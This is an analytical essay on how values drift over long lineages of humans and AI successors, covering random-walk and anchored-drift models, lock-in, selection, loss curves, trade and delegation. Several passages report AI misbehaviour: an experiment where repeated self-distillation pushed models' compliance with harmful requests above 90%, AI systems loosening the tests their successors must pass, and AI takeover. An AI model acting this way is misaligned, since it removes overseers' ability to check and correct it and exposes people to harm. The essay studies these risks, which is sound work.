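The experiments also provide little evidence about what AI systems would do with great power. Nearly all of them involve short conversations, small tasks or choices between written options, and a person can always switch the system off. Surveys of human values have the same limitation, but humans, unlike AI systems, have a record of holding great power. Historians can study thousands of rulers, and societies have built courts, elections and term limits around what those rulers tended to do.

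## When drift accumulates and when it stops

Most studies of families and AI systems follow values through only one or a few handovers, but someone who cares about the distant future needs to know what happens over hundreds. Small changes might add up or cancel out, or values might stay the same for a long time and then be lost in a single handover.

### Three models of a long lineage

We can treat values as positions on a line, in arbitrary units, with the founders at zero. Each generation adds its own random change, typically 0.1 in size and equally likely in either direction.

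In a *random walk*, each generation starts from wherever the previous one ended up. Some changes cancel out, so the distance grows with the square root of the number of generations:

typical distance after n generations = 0.1 × √n

After 100 generations the typical distance is 1, and after 400 it is 2. The growth slows but never stops, which is why Hanson's comparison of value drift to a random walk is so pessimistic. Still, a random walk is a reasonable starting assumption when nothing favours one value over another. *Neutral evolution* (2011) proposes a similar null model for language change, to rule out before looking for other causes.

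In *anchored drift*, something pulls each generation back toward a fixed centre. Suppose each generation keeps only 90% of the previous deviation and then adds its own random change. The variance V, which is the square of the typical distance, shrinks to 81% of its old value and then gains 0.01. It stops growing when the two effects balance:

V = 0.81V + 0.01, so V ≈ 0.053 and the typical distance is √V ≈ 0.23

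A much weaker pull can still stop the drift. If each generation kept 99% of the deviation, the distance would level off at about 0.71.

In *all-or-nothing copying*, each handover either preserves values exactly or loses them. If each handover has an independent 99.9% chance of preserving the values, the chance that they survive 1,000 handovers is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Handovers | Random walk: typical distance | Anchored drift: typical distance | All-or-nothing copying: chance of survival |
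|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 36.8% |

We can't tell from short records which model is right. After three generations, the typical distance is 0.17 in the random walk and 0.16 in anchored drift. The World Values Survey covers less than two generations.

Small differences in reliability also matter more as handovers add up. If values have a 99% chance of surviving each handover, they have almost no chance of surviving 1,000 handovers, while at 99.99% they have a 90% chance. A thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, but if AI systems designed a new successor every week, they would make as many handovers in about 20 years.

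Real changes may also be biased in one direction. If every change includes a bias of 0.03 units the same way, the bias alone moves a random walk 3 units in 100 generations, three times as far as the random part typically moves it. In anchored drift, the same bias moves the lineage only 0.3 units from the centre.

### What anchors human values

Biology partly resets values in each generation. A man who has trained himself to ignore pain will still have a daughter who cries when she falls. Recurring circumstances can have a similar effect. People in every society have had to care for infants, share food and decide whom to trust, so they have reasons to rediscover some of the same values even if nobody teaches them.

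Psychologists have studied a simple form of anchoring called *iterated learning*, in which each person learns from examples produced by the previous person. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal learners ends up reflecting the learners' own starting assumptions, whatever the first teacher believed (recounted in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, 2026).

The proof concerns Bayesian learners, who start with a set of probabilities for the possible answers, called a *prior*, and update it correctly when they see evidence. If the teachers' beliefs are distributed according to the prior, their examples are, on average, what the learners already expected. The learners' beliefs are then distributed the same way, as are those of each later generation. Other distributions fade, because a limited set of examples never fully reveals what the teacher believed.

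Kalish and colleagues tested this with chains of people who learned how one quantity depended on another. Within one to four generations, the chains settled on a straight line in which both quantities rise together, whatever rule they had started with. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) describes a similar result in a model of speech, where the population's average pronunciation settles at the average of the learners' prior and the variation between speakers levels off.

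These results concern straight lines and speech sounds, not moral values, so they don't show how strongly biology and circumstances anchor what people care about. They do show that an anchor doesn't necessarily preserve what the founders wanted. Suppose the founders of a monastery hold ideals 1 unit from the human centre. If each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's deviation, about 0.35 units remain on average after ten generations and almost nothing after fifty. Their successors might still want company, as most people do, long after they had dropped the founders' vow of silence.

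More teaching can prevent this loss. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain of learners can preserve its original message forever if each training session is slightly longer than the last. This might be feasible for AI systems, even though human childhood can't keep getting longer.

The human centre could also move. Genetic engineering might change what children find natural, and new technology might remove the circumstances that taught earlier generations to share or to trust each other. If the centre moved 0.02 units in the same direction every generation, people's values would follow it nearly 2 units in 100 generations, almost twice as far as a random walk would typically take them. This version of the model resembles Garfinkel's view that values changed through history largely because people's way of life did.

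### What could anchor AI values

AI lineages may have a centre too, but it need not be close to human values. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites research that found similar dynamics in learners that use gradient-based optimization, as AI systems do. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of this kind to identify the assumptions built into language models before they are given any evidence. Because neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, such a chain can also degenerate, with the models gradually losing information about the data they started from. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

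A recent experiment shows how changes can build up when nothing ties a model to its starting point. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had language models act as their own teachers. The teacher received a request with a harmless extra cue, such as the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". The student, the same model without the cue, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The updated student then became the next teacher.

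The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. After many rounds with the cue "Excellent", compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31% to 97% for one model and from 26% to 94% for another. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not cause such a rise. In a more realistic version, simulated users praised the model's refusals, yet compliance rose to as much as 64%.

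Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes how the teacher begins its answers and that repeated training amplifies the change. This would make the process more like a random walk with a steady bias than a purely random one. The effect was stronger in larger models. Random harmless requests did not produce it, but harmless ones that an algorithm had selected for the purpose did. The experiment covered only two families of fairly small models and measured refusals rather than values as a whole.

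A developer could try to prevent such drift by keeping a *reference copy*, an unchanged version of an early system, and comparing later systems with it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (learned parameters) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It says it wants to keep the option of making old models available again. Stored weights can help prevent drift only if someone uses them to check or correct later models.

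*SAHOO* (2026) proposes checks that measure drift across rounds of self-improvement and compare it with thresholds learned from earlier data. How much total drift such checks allow depends on which version each new system is compared with. If a developer only rejects systems that differ from their predecessor by more than 0.1 units, a hundred successors in a row could pass, and the last could be 10 units from the original. If the developer rejects any system more than 0.3 units from a fixed reference copy, the lineage stays within 0.3 units of that copy however long it becomes, as long as the test measures the right thing.

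A written constitution could also limit drift. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The wording can stay the same for centuries, but later systems might interpret it differently, and its writers may want to change it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that Anthropic expects to make important changes to the document, and that OpenAI writes its equivalent for models no more than three months ahead.

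An AI system that redesigns the process for choosing successors could also loosen the tests those successors have to pass. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that people must then recheck any earlier guarantees. Researchers have proved that some idealized agents would preserve their goals under certain conditions, but it is still unclear how well safeguards would hold over long sequences of updates to real systems.

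### The case that AI could end drift

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could preserve detailed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

Part of their argument is that an institution can protect information from random errors by keeping many digital copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. The chance that errors corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and keeping them in different places protects them from local disasters. The institution could also store a whole mind, which would preserve much more than a written law can. People could restart the mind and ask what it thinks about a new technology, which they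 can't do with the writers of the Bible.

Even if a system is stored perfectly, its values may change as it runs, because it has to learn about the world and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest restarting the original for important decisions. The institution could restart several copies and give them the same facts in different orders, since the order alone should not change their conclusions. Copies that had learned less could also supervise those that had learned more, and interrupt them if they seemed to have drifted.

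Majority votes can remove random drift. In the all-or-nothing model, if three systems voted at every handover and the institution reset any that had drifted, the chance of surviving 1,000 handovers would rise from 37% to about 99.7%. This works only if the systems fail independently, because systems that shared a flaw could all vote for the same mistake.

An institution that feared drift enough could also refuse to consider troubling arguments, or halt philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do this, but they are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because it could stagnate. They are less certain that anyone could exclude every source of drift while the system continued to learn. They claim only that such stability is feasible, not that people will choose it, and they assume that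 the institution has the support of most of the world's economic and military power.

William MacAskill thinks lasting lock-in is feasible and fairly likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that the instability of past societies is weak evidence about the future because many of its causes could disappear. Rulers have always died and could never fully choose the values of the people who replaced them. Digital rulers could live indefinitely and design citizens who supported them. New inventions would stop upsetting society once there was little left to invent. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners might keep them forever.

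A group could secure permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep its power for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He judges, without a formal model, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century.

### Selection among competing values

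Even if individual AI systems never changed their values, competition could still change which values control the future. Agents that value hard work, for example, might gain resources faster than agents that value leisure. A sufficiently patient agent could avoid this disadvantage by copying whatever strategy worked best, for a million years if necessary, and using the resources it gained for its own goals later.

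But that plan works only if the poetry-loving mind can easily make sure its successors also love poetry. If aligning successors is difficult, the mind has to test each new design, reject some of the most capable ones and limit how many copies it sends out of reach. A rival that is happy for its successors to have power whatever they value can skip all this. Countries faced a similar choice when they founded distant colonies. Many later broke away, but some became very influential and spread much of the founding country's culture.

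Suppose careful agents start with 99% of the world's resources and increase them by 10% per period, while careless agents increase theirs by 11%. The careful agents' share would fall to 52% after 500 periods and about 1% after 1,000, even though none of their values had changed.

The careless agents' advantage may not last long. If alignment can be solved once and for all, later checks might take almost no effort compared with the value of a new successor, and careful agents could copy the solution as easily as any other software. Competition might also weaken when there are no new resources to claim. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a coalition that already dominated the world would not lose to a tiny rival just because the rival's values were slightly more efficient. Those who expect competition to continue can answer that the coalition's own departments and subsystems might compete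 for influence, and that a coalition that suppressed all such competition could stagnate and eventually fall apart.

Brendan Kelters is more pessimistic. He argues that if AI became sufficiently advanced and widespread, selection would gradually erode its alignment, no matter how much progress people made in aligning individual systems. He calls this "Systematic Alignment Decay" and thinks it could happen without rogue AIs or superhuman intelligence. He proposes restricting AI, which he considers necessary for nearly any tolerable, lasting future.

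Selection could still produce a future in which people today would see some value. For example, it might work against an agent that wanted only paperclips if that agent used a large share of its resources to keep its goal fixed. Inherited traits can also survive competition, as animals still have features that their ancestors acquired hundreds of millions of years ago. But if competition can stop AI systems from locking in bad values, it could also remove good ones.

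### Lasting mistakes and continued drift

Exact copying prevents later drift, but it makes an error in the first handover permanent. If the first AI system's values are 0.5 units from its creators' values and every successor copies them perfectly, the distance is still 0.5 units after a thousand handovers. If human values would otherwise follow the random walk, they would typically be 0.5 units from where they are now after 25 generations, and exact copying would do better from then on. Exact copying would do worse if human values would instead stay within about 0.23 units of where they are now.

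The choice also depends on whether later generations can repair mistakes. If the first handover succeeds 70% of the time and every later one copies exactly, the chance that the values are right stays at 70% forever. Suppose instead that at each later handover, right values have a 1% chance of going wrong and wrong values have a 20% chance of being repaired. In the long run, the values are right 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95% of the time, even if the first handover failed. Without repairs, the same 1% failure rate would almost certainly destroy the right values eventually.

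For a similar reason, Anthropic wants people to be able to oversee and correct Claude's values for now. Mistaken beliefs or flaws can make current models behave harmfully. Correcting values requires someone who still knows the right ones, so a reference copy could help here too. But if the copy contains the original mistake, restoring it will bring the mistake back.

The creators' own values may be mistaken too. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, people who design their children or AI successors to agree with them could end that progress even if every handover succeeds. People who could edit their own minds might also stop their own views from changing, for example by making their faith immune to future evidence.

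Early choices could last even if nobody tries to preserve them. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes several ways this could happen. Developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, and companies hesitate to rewrite rules that many teams have agreed on. Customers also build software that relies on a model's existing behavior. If AI systems began improving very quickly, supervisors might keep applying the old rules because they had no time to write better ones, and a much more capable system could end up following rules written for a modest assistant.

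The essay recommends preparing alternatives, including draft rules, training data and tests, so that developers could switch quickly. It also advises developers to be particularly careful when AI systems gain a new ability, because the first habits may set a lasting precedent. For example, developers have not yet settled how honest an AI agent should be when it bargains with a stranger on its user's behalf.

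Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could block every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would leave room to correct mistakes while preventing random drift. But a flawed voting system could be just as permanent as a flawed goal, and people who wanted different values would have a strong incentive to influence the voters.

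They also point out that society could gradually become more stable, giving people hundreds of years to decide what to keep. The early stages would still be risky, because a government could use temporary powers to make itself permanent, as in MacAskill's example.

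## How fast value falls as values diverge

If a lineage's values have drifted 0.3 units from its founders' values, it may have lost almost nothing by the founders' standard, or almost everything. To turn a distance into a loss, we need a *loss curve*, which gives the share of value lost at each distance.

A common choice is quadratic loss, in which the share of value lost is the square of the gap between the two sets of values. A gap of 0.1 loses 1%, and a gap of 0.3 loses 9%. Small gaps lose little because a smooth function is nearly flat around its maximum. For example, someone who likes a room at 20 degrees hardly notices 21 but minds 23 well over three times as much.

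The formula hides an assumption about the width of the hill:

share lost = (gap ÷ width)²

A gap of 0.1 reduces value by 1% if the curve's width is 1, and by 100% if the width is 0.1. So someone who thinks value is fragile can accept that the curve is smooth and argue that it is very narrow.

The table shows the share of value kept under four curves. In the product column, value is the product of ten factors, and the successor falls short of the ideal by the stated gap on each factor.

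| Gap | Quadratic (width 1) | Linear | Product of ten factors | Value halves with every 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 80% | 11% | a millionth |
| 0.3 | 91% | 70% | 3% | a billionth |

The last column resembles Yudkowsky's expectation that value falls rapidly with each small change to a description of happiness. Nobody can plot the true curve, because there is no accepted way to measure the gap between two sets of values.

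Values can also diverge in only some of the successors. Suppose 1% of them, holding 1% of the resources, share the founders' values exactly, while the rest use their resources for things the founders consider worthless. If value is proportional to resources, the founders keep 1% of the value. Suppose instead that value is logarithmic, so that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, and that it rises from zero at one unit of resources to its maximum at 10²⁰ units. A 1% share is 10¹⁸ units, which keeps 18/20 of the value, or 90%. A millionth of the resources would keep 70%.

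### When value is a product

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may behave like a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A high score on one factor then can't make up for a low score on another, as it could if the factors were added. A world of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so would a world of many kinds of happy drones engineered to serve, because it lacks freedom.

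In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71. A product can also be small when no single score is very low. If ten factors each reach 80%, only about 11% of the value remains, even though a visitor to that world might find nothing badly wrong.

One toy model treats a future's value as the product of five factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is only 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. The expected value is therefore about 6.5% of the value of a future at that one-in-a-thousand threshold.

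The expected product depends heavily on whether the five factors are independent. If one cause, such as how carefully people reason, gave them all the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as with independent factors, even though each factor's average stayed the same.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many mistakes that could survive in a rich and free society. People might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, or use up resources too quickly. No policy on digital minds is safe on every reasonable moral view. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds might have much worse lives than they could have. But if digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber everyone else and control society, and a view that gives special importance to human values would count that as losing almost all of the future's value.

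They also argue that serious moral flaws are normal. Past societies had slavery and cruel punishments. Religious believers, environmentalists and socialists would each say, for different reasons, that the present world has squandered much of its potential. This is good evidence that flaws are common, but it doesn't show that their effects multiply. The same evidence would fit a model in which each flaw subtracts a fixed amount of value.

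Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of the best lives. This one problem causes a large loss, but an average life is still worth a lot. The example therefore supports a milder rule than multiplying the factors together, which would make a life nearly worthless if any one factor scored near zero.

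One critic objects that a product of positive factors can approach zero but never fall below it. The future could be worse than an empty universe, since people might spread suffering wild animals across the universe, ignore the suffering of digital minds, or punish wrongdoers far too harshly. Allowing negative factors doesn't solve the problem, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world that was both cruel and unfree could come out as good.

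A better model would subtract the bad from the good before multiplying by the size of the civilisation. If each galaxy contained slightly more bad than good, settling twice as many would do twice as much harm. The critic concludes that giving humanity more power could make the future worse.

The number of factors also affects how much value can be recovered by perfecting one of them. With ten factors at 80%, perfecting one raises the total from 10.7% to 13.4%. With a hundred, it raises the total from about 2 parts in 10 billion to 2.5. Both are improvements of a quarter, but with a hundred factors almost all the value is still lost.

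### Easygoing and fussy standards

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do. More precisely, they consider the futures that could follow if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if very few of those futures, say fewer than 1%, are at least half as valuable as the best feasible one.

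Views on which value is proportional to resources are fussy partly because of scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

The other is efficiency, since the best use of resources may be far better than a merely good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other kinds of mind might be capable of much more intense experiences. If the best use of a galaxy produced a thousand times as much value as a pleasant ordinary civilisation, then filling every galaxy with such civilisations would achieve only 0.1% of the possible value.

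Moorhouse and MacAskill think a limit on how much value is possible makes only a narrow group of views easygoing, by letting a modest civilisation get close to the limit. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilisations, anything humanity does will change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve that flattens gradually is almost straight, so humanity's contribution would still be almost proportional to the resources it used.

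If the limit instead applies only to the difference humanity makes, it matters how the view combines goods and bads. It could put them on separate curves and then subtract, or subtract first and put the result on a curve. To illustrate, let x units of good be worth x ÷ (x + 3), which never exceeds 1, and let bads count in the same way.

| Future | Separate curves | Subtract first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 10/13 − 1/4 = 0.52 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
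| 5 units of good, none of bad | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Valuing goods and bads on separate curves favours the smaller, cleaner future, and in a large civilisation this preference becomes extreme. Suppose one happy solar system takes goods halfway to their limit, and one miserable solar system takes bads halfway to theirs. A civilisation then settles all 10²² stars within reach, and every system is happy except one, which is miserable. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5, so one miserable system in 10²² reduces the value of the future to no more than half the maximum.

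Subtracting first avoids this and gives an easygoing view, but it also has odd results. A million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by a million galaxies of joy, would add nothing, so a future that contained them and one happy solar system would be only as good as that solar system alone. A tiny change in the balance can therefore move a future from worthless to excellent. If the view sets no limit on how bad a future can be, it may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

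Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the correct view is probably fussy. Their argument is strongest against the idea that any limit on value makes good futures easy to reach. It is weaker against someone who is sure that a world of a hundred billion free and happy people would be a great success. That person may find the oddities of subtracting first easier to accept than the claim that such a world achieves almost nothing.

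People who are unsure which view is right could average the values the views assign. If two views give this small utopia 0.8 and a third gives it 0.0001, the average is about 0.53. But this method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the third view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. The methods they prefer give the third view more influence, which makes the average fussier.

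A future that scores low on a fussy scale need not be bleak. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future worth 0.001% of the best feasible one as hollow. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might score no higher.

### When trade recovers the value

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people could reach a very good future even if few possible futures are very good. This could happen if they all came to agree on what is good, but the essay argues that such agreement is unlikely. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Similarly, people may agree on the value of health and wealth now because they have reflected little so far and because both are useful for almost any purpose.

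The essay presents trade as more promising. In an invented example, one group wants ordinary happy lives and needs only the Milky Way to achieve 99% of what it values, while another wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. The first group starts with 99% of all galaxies and the second with 1%. Without trade, the second group gets 1% of what it wants. But if the first group keeps the Milky Way and sells the rest, both can get nearly everything they want.

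The second group needs something to offer. It might give up its claim to nearby stars, which the first group wants to live among, or hand over goods now in return for distant galaxies later. Groups can also trade because they want different kinds of planet or have different attitudes to risk.

Trade can also help if one thing satisfies both sides. If a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares only about wisdom split their resources equally, each would get half of what it wanted. If they instead built one society together whose members were 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each would get 90%.

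Pooling resources to make a mixture works badly if both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. The mixture might be almost worthless to both, and each would do better to keep its own resources. A group with 1% of the galaxies would then get about 1% of the value.

Similar values can even make trade harder. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. No act of worship can serve both gods, but either Annie or Bob could probably make a good bargain with Claudia. So once people can trade, the size of the gap between their values is a poor guide to how much they will lose.

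If the correct view is one on which more resources are always better, much depends on what share of resources its supporters hold before trading begins. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. With one altruist per thousand people, that would be 1%. Forethought reasons that few people today want things on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Great wealth could change this by making many more people want whole galaxies for themselves.

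The timing of bargaining matters for the same reason. People who bargain before they are rich might settle for comfortable lives and leave distant galaxies to others, but once they have every comfort, they may want each additional galaxy as much as the last.

Advanced AI could make bargains easier to find and contracts much harder to break. But trade cannot help anyone who has nothing to offer. If a small group seizes all power, everyone else's values will shape the future only if that group already cares about them. The same would be true for humans after a complete AI takeover. A majority could also block valuable trades by banning things that a minority prizes but the majority doesn't care for.

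### Threats and indifference

The ability to bargain also makes it possible to threaten. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, so either way he would have been better off if Alice had never existed.

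Threats that people carry out can destroy far more value than the resources they use could have created. Suppose 99% of resources go to the best possible purposes and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit of resources spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on the best purposes does good. The total is 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. The table gives the essay's judgements about whether trade would lead to a future worth at least half as much as the best feasible one.

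| How the standard works | No threats carried out | Threats carried out with a small but meaningful share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Limited value, subtract first, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Limited value, subtract first, bads weighted heavily | Likely | Unlikely |
| Limited value, separate curves | Likely | Unlikely, and probably zero or worse |
| Value proportional to resources | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims fit with it | Unlikely, with the same exception if bads are not weighted heavily |

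Forethought says it has not looked into threats closely. Few people publish on the subject, partly because describing threats might encourage them. Forethought is also unsure whether groups with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Trade can also fail if nobody wants the valuable thing. Greater wealth may not solve this, because even very rich people might keep spending mostly on themselves. A person can use only so many houses, but some selfish wants have no natural limit. People might want ever more copies of themselves, or larger monuments than their rivals have.

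Billionaires' current giving offers limited support for the hopeful view. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is less encouraging than Greenblatt's account of how much the richest people give.

If nobody aims at what is good, people will reach it only by coincidence or through some hidden connection between what they want and what is valuable. For example, successors with almost any goal will gather knowledge, so the future will contain some value if knowledge is good in itself. But they would probably gather less than successors who valued knowledge for its own sake. Self-interest might also lead people to give themselves wonderful experiences, but the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike their own.

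### When a better-informed successor is worth the gap

The discussion so far has covered only the losses from a gap in values. A successor may also know more than its creator, and the gains from its better knowledge can outweigh those losses.

An economics thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum models this choice. Suppose a government must make one large, irreversible investment in climate technology. Waiting would show which technology works best, but a party that cares less about the climate may win the next election. In the model, each generation can either make an irreversible decision or pass it on. The loss has two parts:

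loss = (error of fact)² + (gap in values)²

Suppose that waiting would reduce the expected squared error of fact by 0.04, from 0.05 to 0.01. If the successor's values differ by 0.1, the gap adds a loss of 0.01, so waiting reduces the total loss by 0.03. If they differ by 0.3, the gap adds a loss of 0.09, so waiting increases the total loss by 0.05. Waiting breaks even when the values differ by 0.2.

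This result depends on the loss curve. If a gap of 0.1 caused a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same saving would not make up for the loss. The thesis finds that with a linear curve, generations either pass the decision on as far as they can or make it immediately.

Successors can also pass the decision on. Suppose values shift by 0.1 in the same direction with each of three generations, and each delay reduces the loss from factual errors by 0.015. A grandmother would like her daughter to decide, because she would gain 0.015 from fewer errors and lose only 0.01 from the difference in values. But the daughter faces the same choice and will leave the decision to her own child, whose values differ from the grandmother's by 0.2. The grandmother would then lose 0.04 and gain only 0.03 from the two delays, so she decides at once herself.

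The family would do better if the daughter could promise to decide. The thesis also considers paying early generations to be patient and taxing later ones, who get a decision closer to their own values. In practice, early generations would consume more and leave the debt to their descendants.

The result is different if each generation's values vary randomly around a fixed average. A generation with typical values can expect its successors to be fairly similar, so it waits to decide. One with unusual values expects its successors to be closer to the average and less like itself, so it decides while it can. Decisions are therefore more likely to reflect unusual values than typical ones, which is a reason to be wary of any generation that wants to decide early.

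*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the same trade-off for AI systems. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She would open it, for an average gain of 2. She could instead leave the choice to Bob, who can first rule out one of the wrong values. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability. If he shared her values, leaving the choice to him would raise her average gain to 2.33. His bias reduces it to 1.92, so she does slightly better to decide for herself.

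A successor may also have options that its creator lacks. In another example, Bob has the same values and beliefs as Alice but can open two good boxes that she cannot reach. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 by herself and 1.9 through Bob, so she would gain even if he kept 1 for himself. Having more options can also do harm, since a misaligned agent may be able to cause much worse outcomes than its creator could have.

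Herrmann and colleagues prove that preferring an agent's choice in *every* possible decision requires nearly perfect alignment. The creator would have to agree with how the agent ranked her options once she knew what it believed and wanted. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment. Letting an AI system run a power grid, for example, might make sense even if its values differed noticeably from ours. Handing over the whole future is closer to delegating every decision, but even then the successor could make a few bad choices as long as it did better on the whole.

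*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that some advisers are so biased that hiring them is worse than making the best uninformed choice, even though they learn useful facts.

The creator may not know how large the gap is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers someone who knows only the largest possible bias and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Her best rule is the one she would use if she were certain the bias was that large. In the earlier example, if the gap could be anything up to 0.3, a creator this cautious would treat it as 0.3 and not wait. Someone who thought every gap from 0 to 0.3 equally likely would expect to lose 0.03 on average from the gap, less than the 0.04 that waiting saves, and would wait.

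### Steady drift and sudden loss

A commenter on the thesis had instead been modelling drift as a small chance each year that a philanthropist or their heirs will take the money and spend it on worthless things. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* similarly lists value drift, along with extinction and expropriation, among the risks that are reasons to spend sooner. If the other risks justify a discount rate of 2% a year and value drift adds 1%, the total is 3%. Waiting is worthwhile if learning and investment returns are worth more than that.

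A small drift in values that is certain to happen can cause the same expected loss in the first year as a small risk of losing everything, but a very different loss later. The table compares a steady shift of 0.1 a year in one direction, a random shift of typically 0.1 a year, and a 1% chance each year of losing everything. For both kinds of shift, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the original values.

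| Years | Steady drift | Random drift (expected loss) | 1% yearly chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Random drift causes almost the same expected loss as the risk of total loss. Steady drift is much worse because the changes add up before the formula squares them.

The commenter also noticed that steady drift can upset a plan for when to spend. If values either survive intact or disappear, a philanthropist who still has the original values will still agree with the original plan. If values shift a little every year, the person deciding whether to wait another year always has slightly different values, and may wait longer than the founder would have wanted. A founder who expects this may do better to spend the money much sooner.

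## Published estimates and the expected loss

Published figures for how much value would be lost if successors had different values from their creators are guesses, because nobody can plot the true loss curve. People often publish guesses about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but only a few have estimated how much value would remain afterwards.

The most direct numbers come from an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that began when Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked readers for the best case that AI could cause a catastrophe this century. Greenblatt replied, and their exchange turned to how bad it would be for AI systems to take control. Greenblatt had spent about one day on that question, and he guessed that the people whose judgement he might trust had given it less than three years of full-time work combined. Barnett said he hadn't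 thought much about his exact numbers.

| Writer and date | Future | Value | Baseline | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | Average over all outcomes, allowing for failed alignment | 10–20% lost | No failure of alignment | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, 23 December 2023 | Aliens in control | 50–90% kept | Human control | His own reflective values |
| Greenblatt, 23 December 2023 | AI systems that take over | 10–30% kept | Human control | His own reflective values |
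| Barnett, 24 December 2023 | Aligned AI in 100 years | 50% kept | Aligned AI now | His own values, which favour people alive now |
| Barnett, 24 December 2023 | Unaligned AI now | 15% kept | Aligned AI now | As above |
| Barnett, 24 December 2023 | Unaligned AI in 100 years | 25% kept | Aligned AI now | As above |
| MacAskill for Forethought, August 2025 | Average future if humanity survives | Under 10% kept | Best feasible future | What is impartially good |
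| Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026 | Compromise between reasonable moral views | Under 10% kept | Optimal future | The right values, if there are any |
| Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026 | Nobody optimizes for any moral view | Under 10% kept | The compromise future | Not stated |

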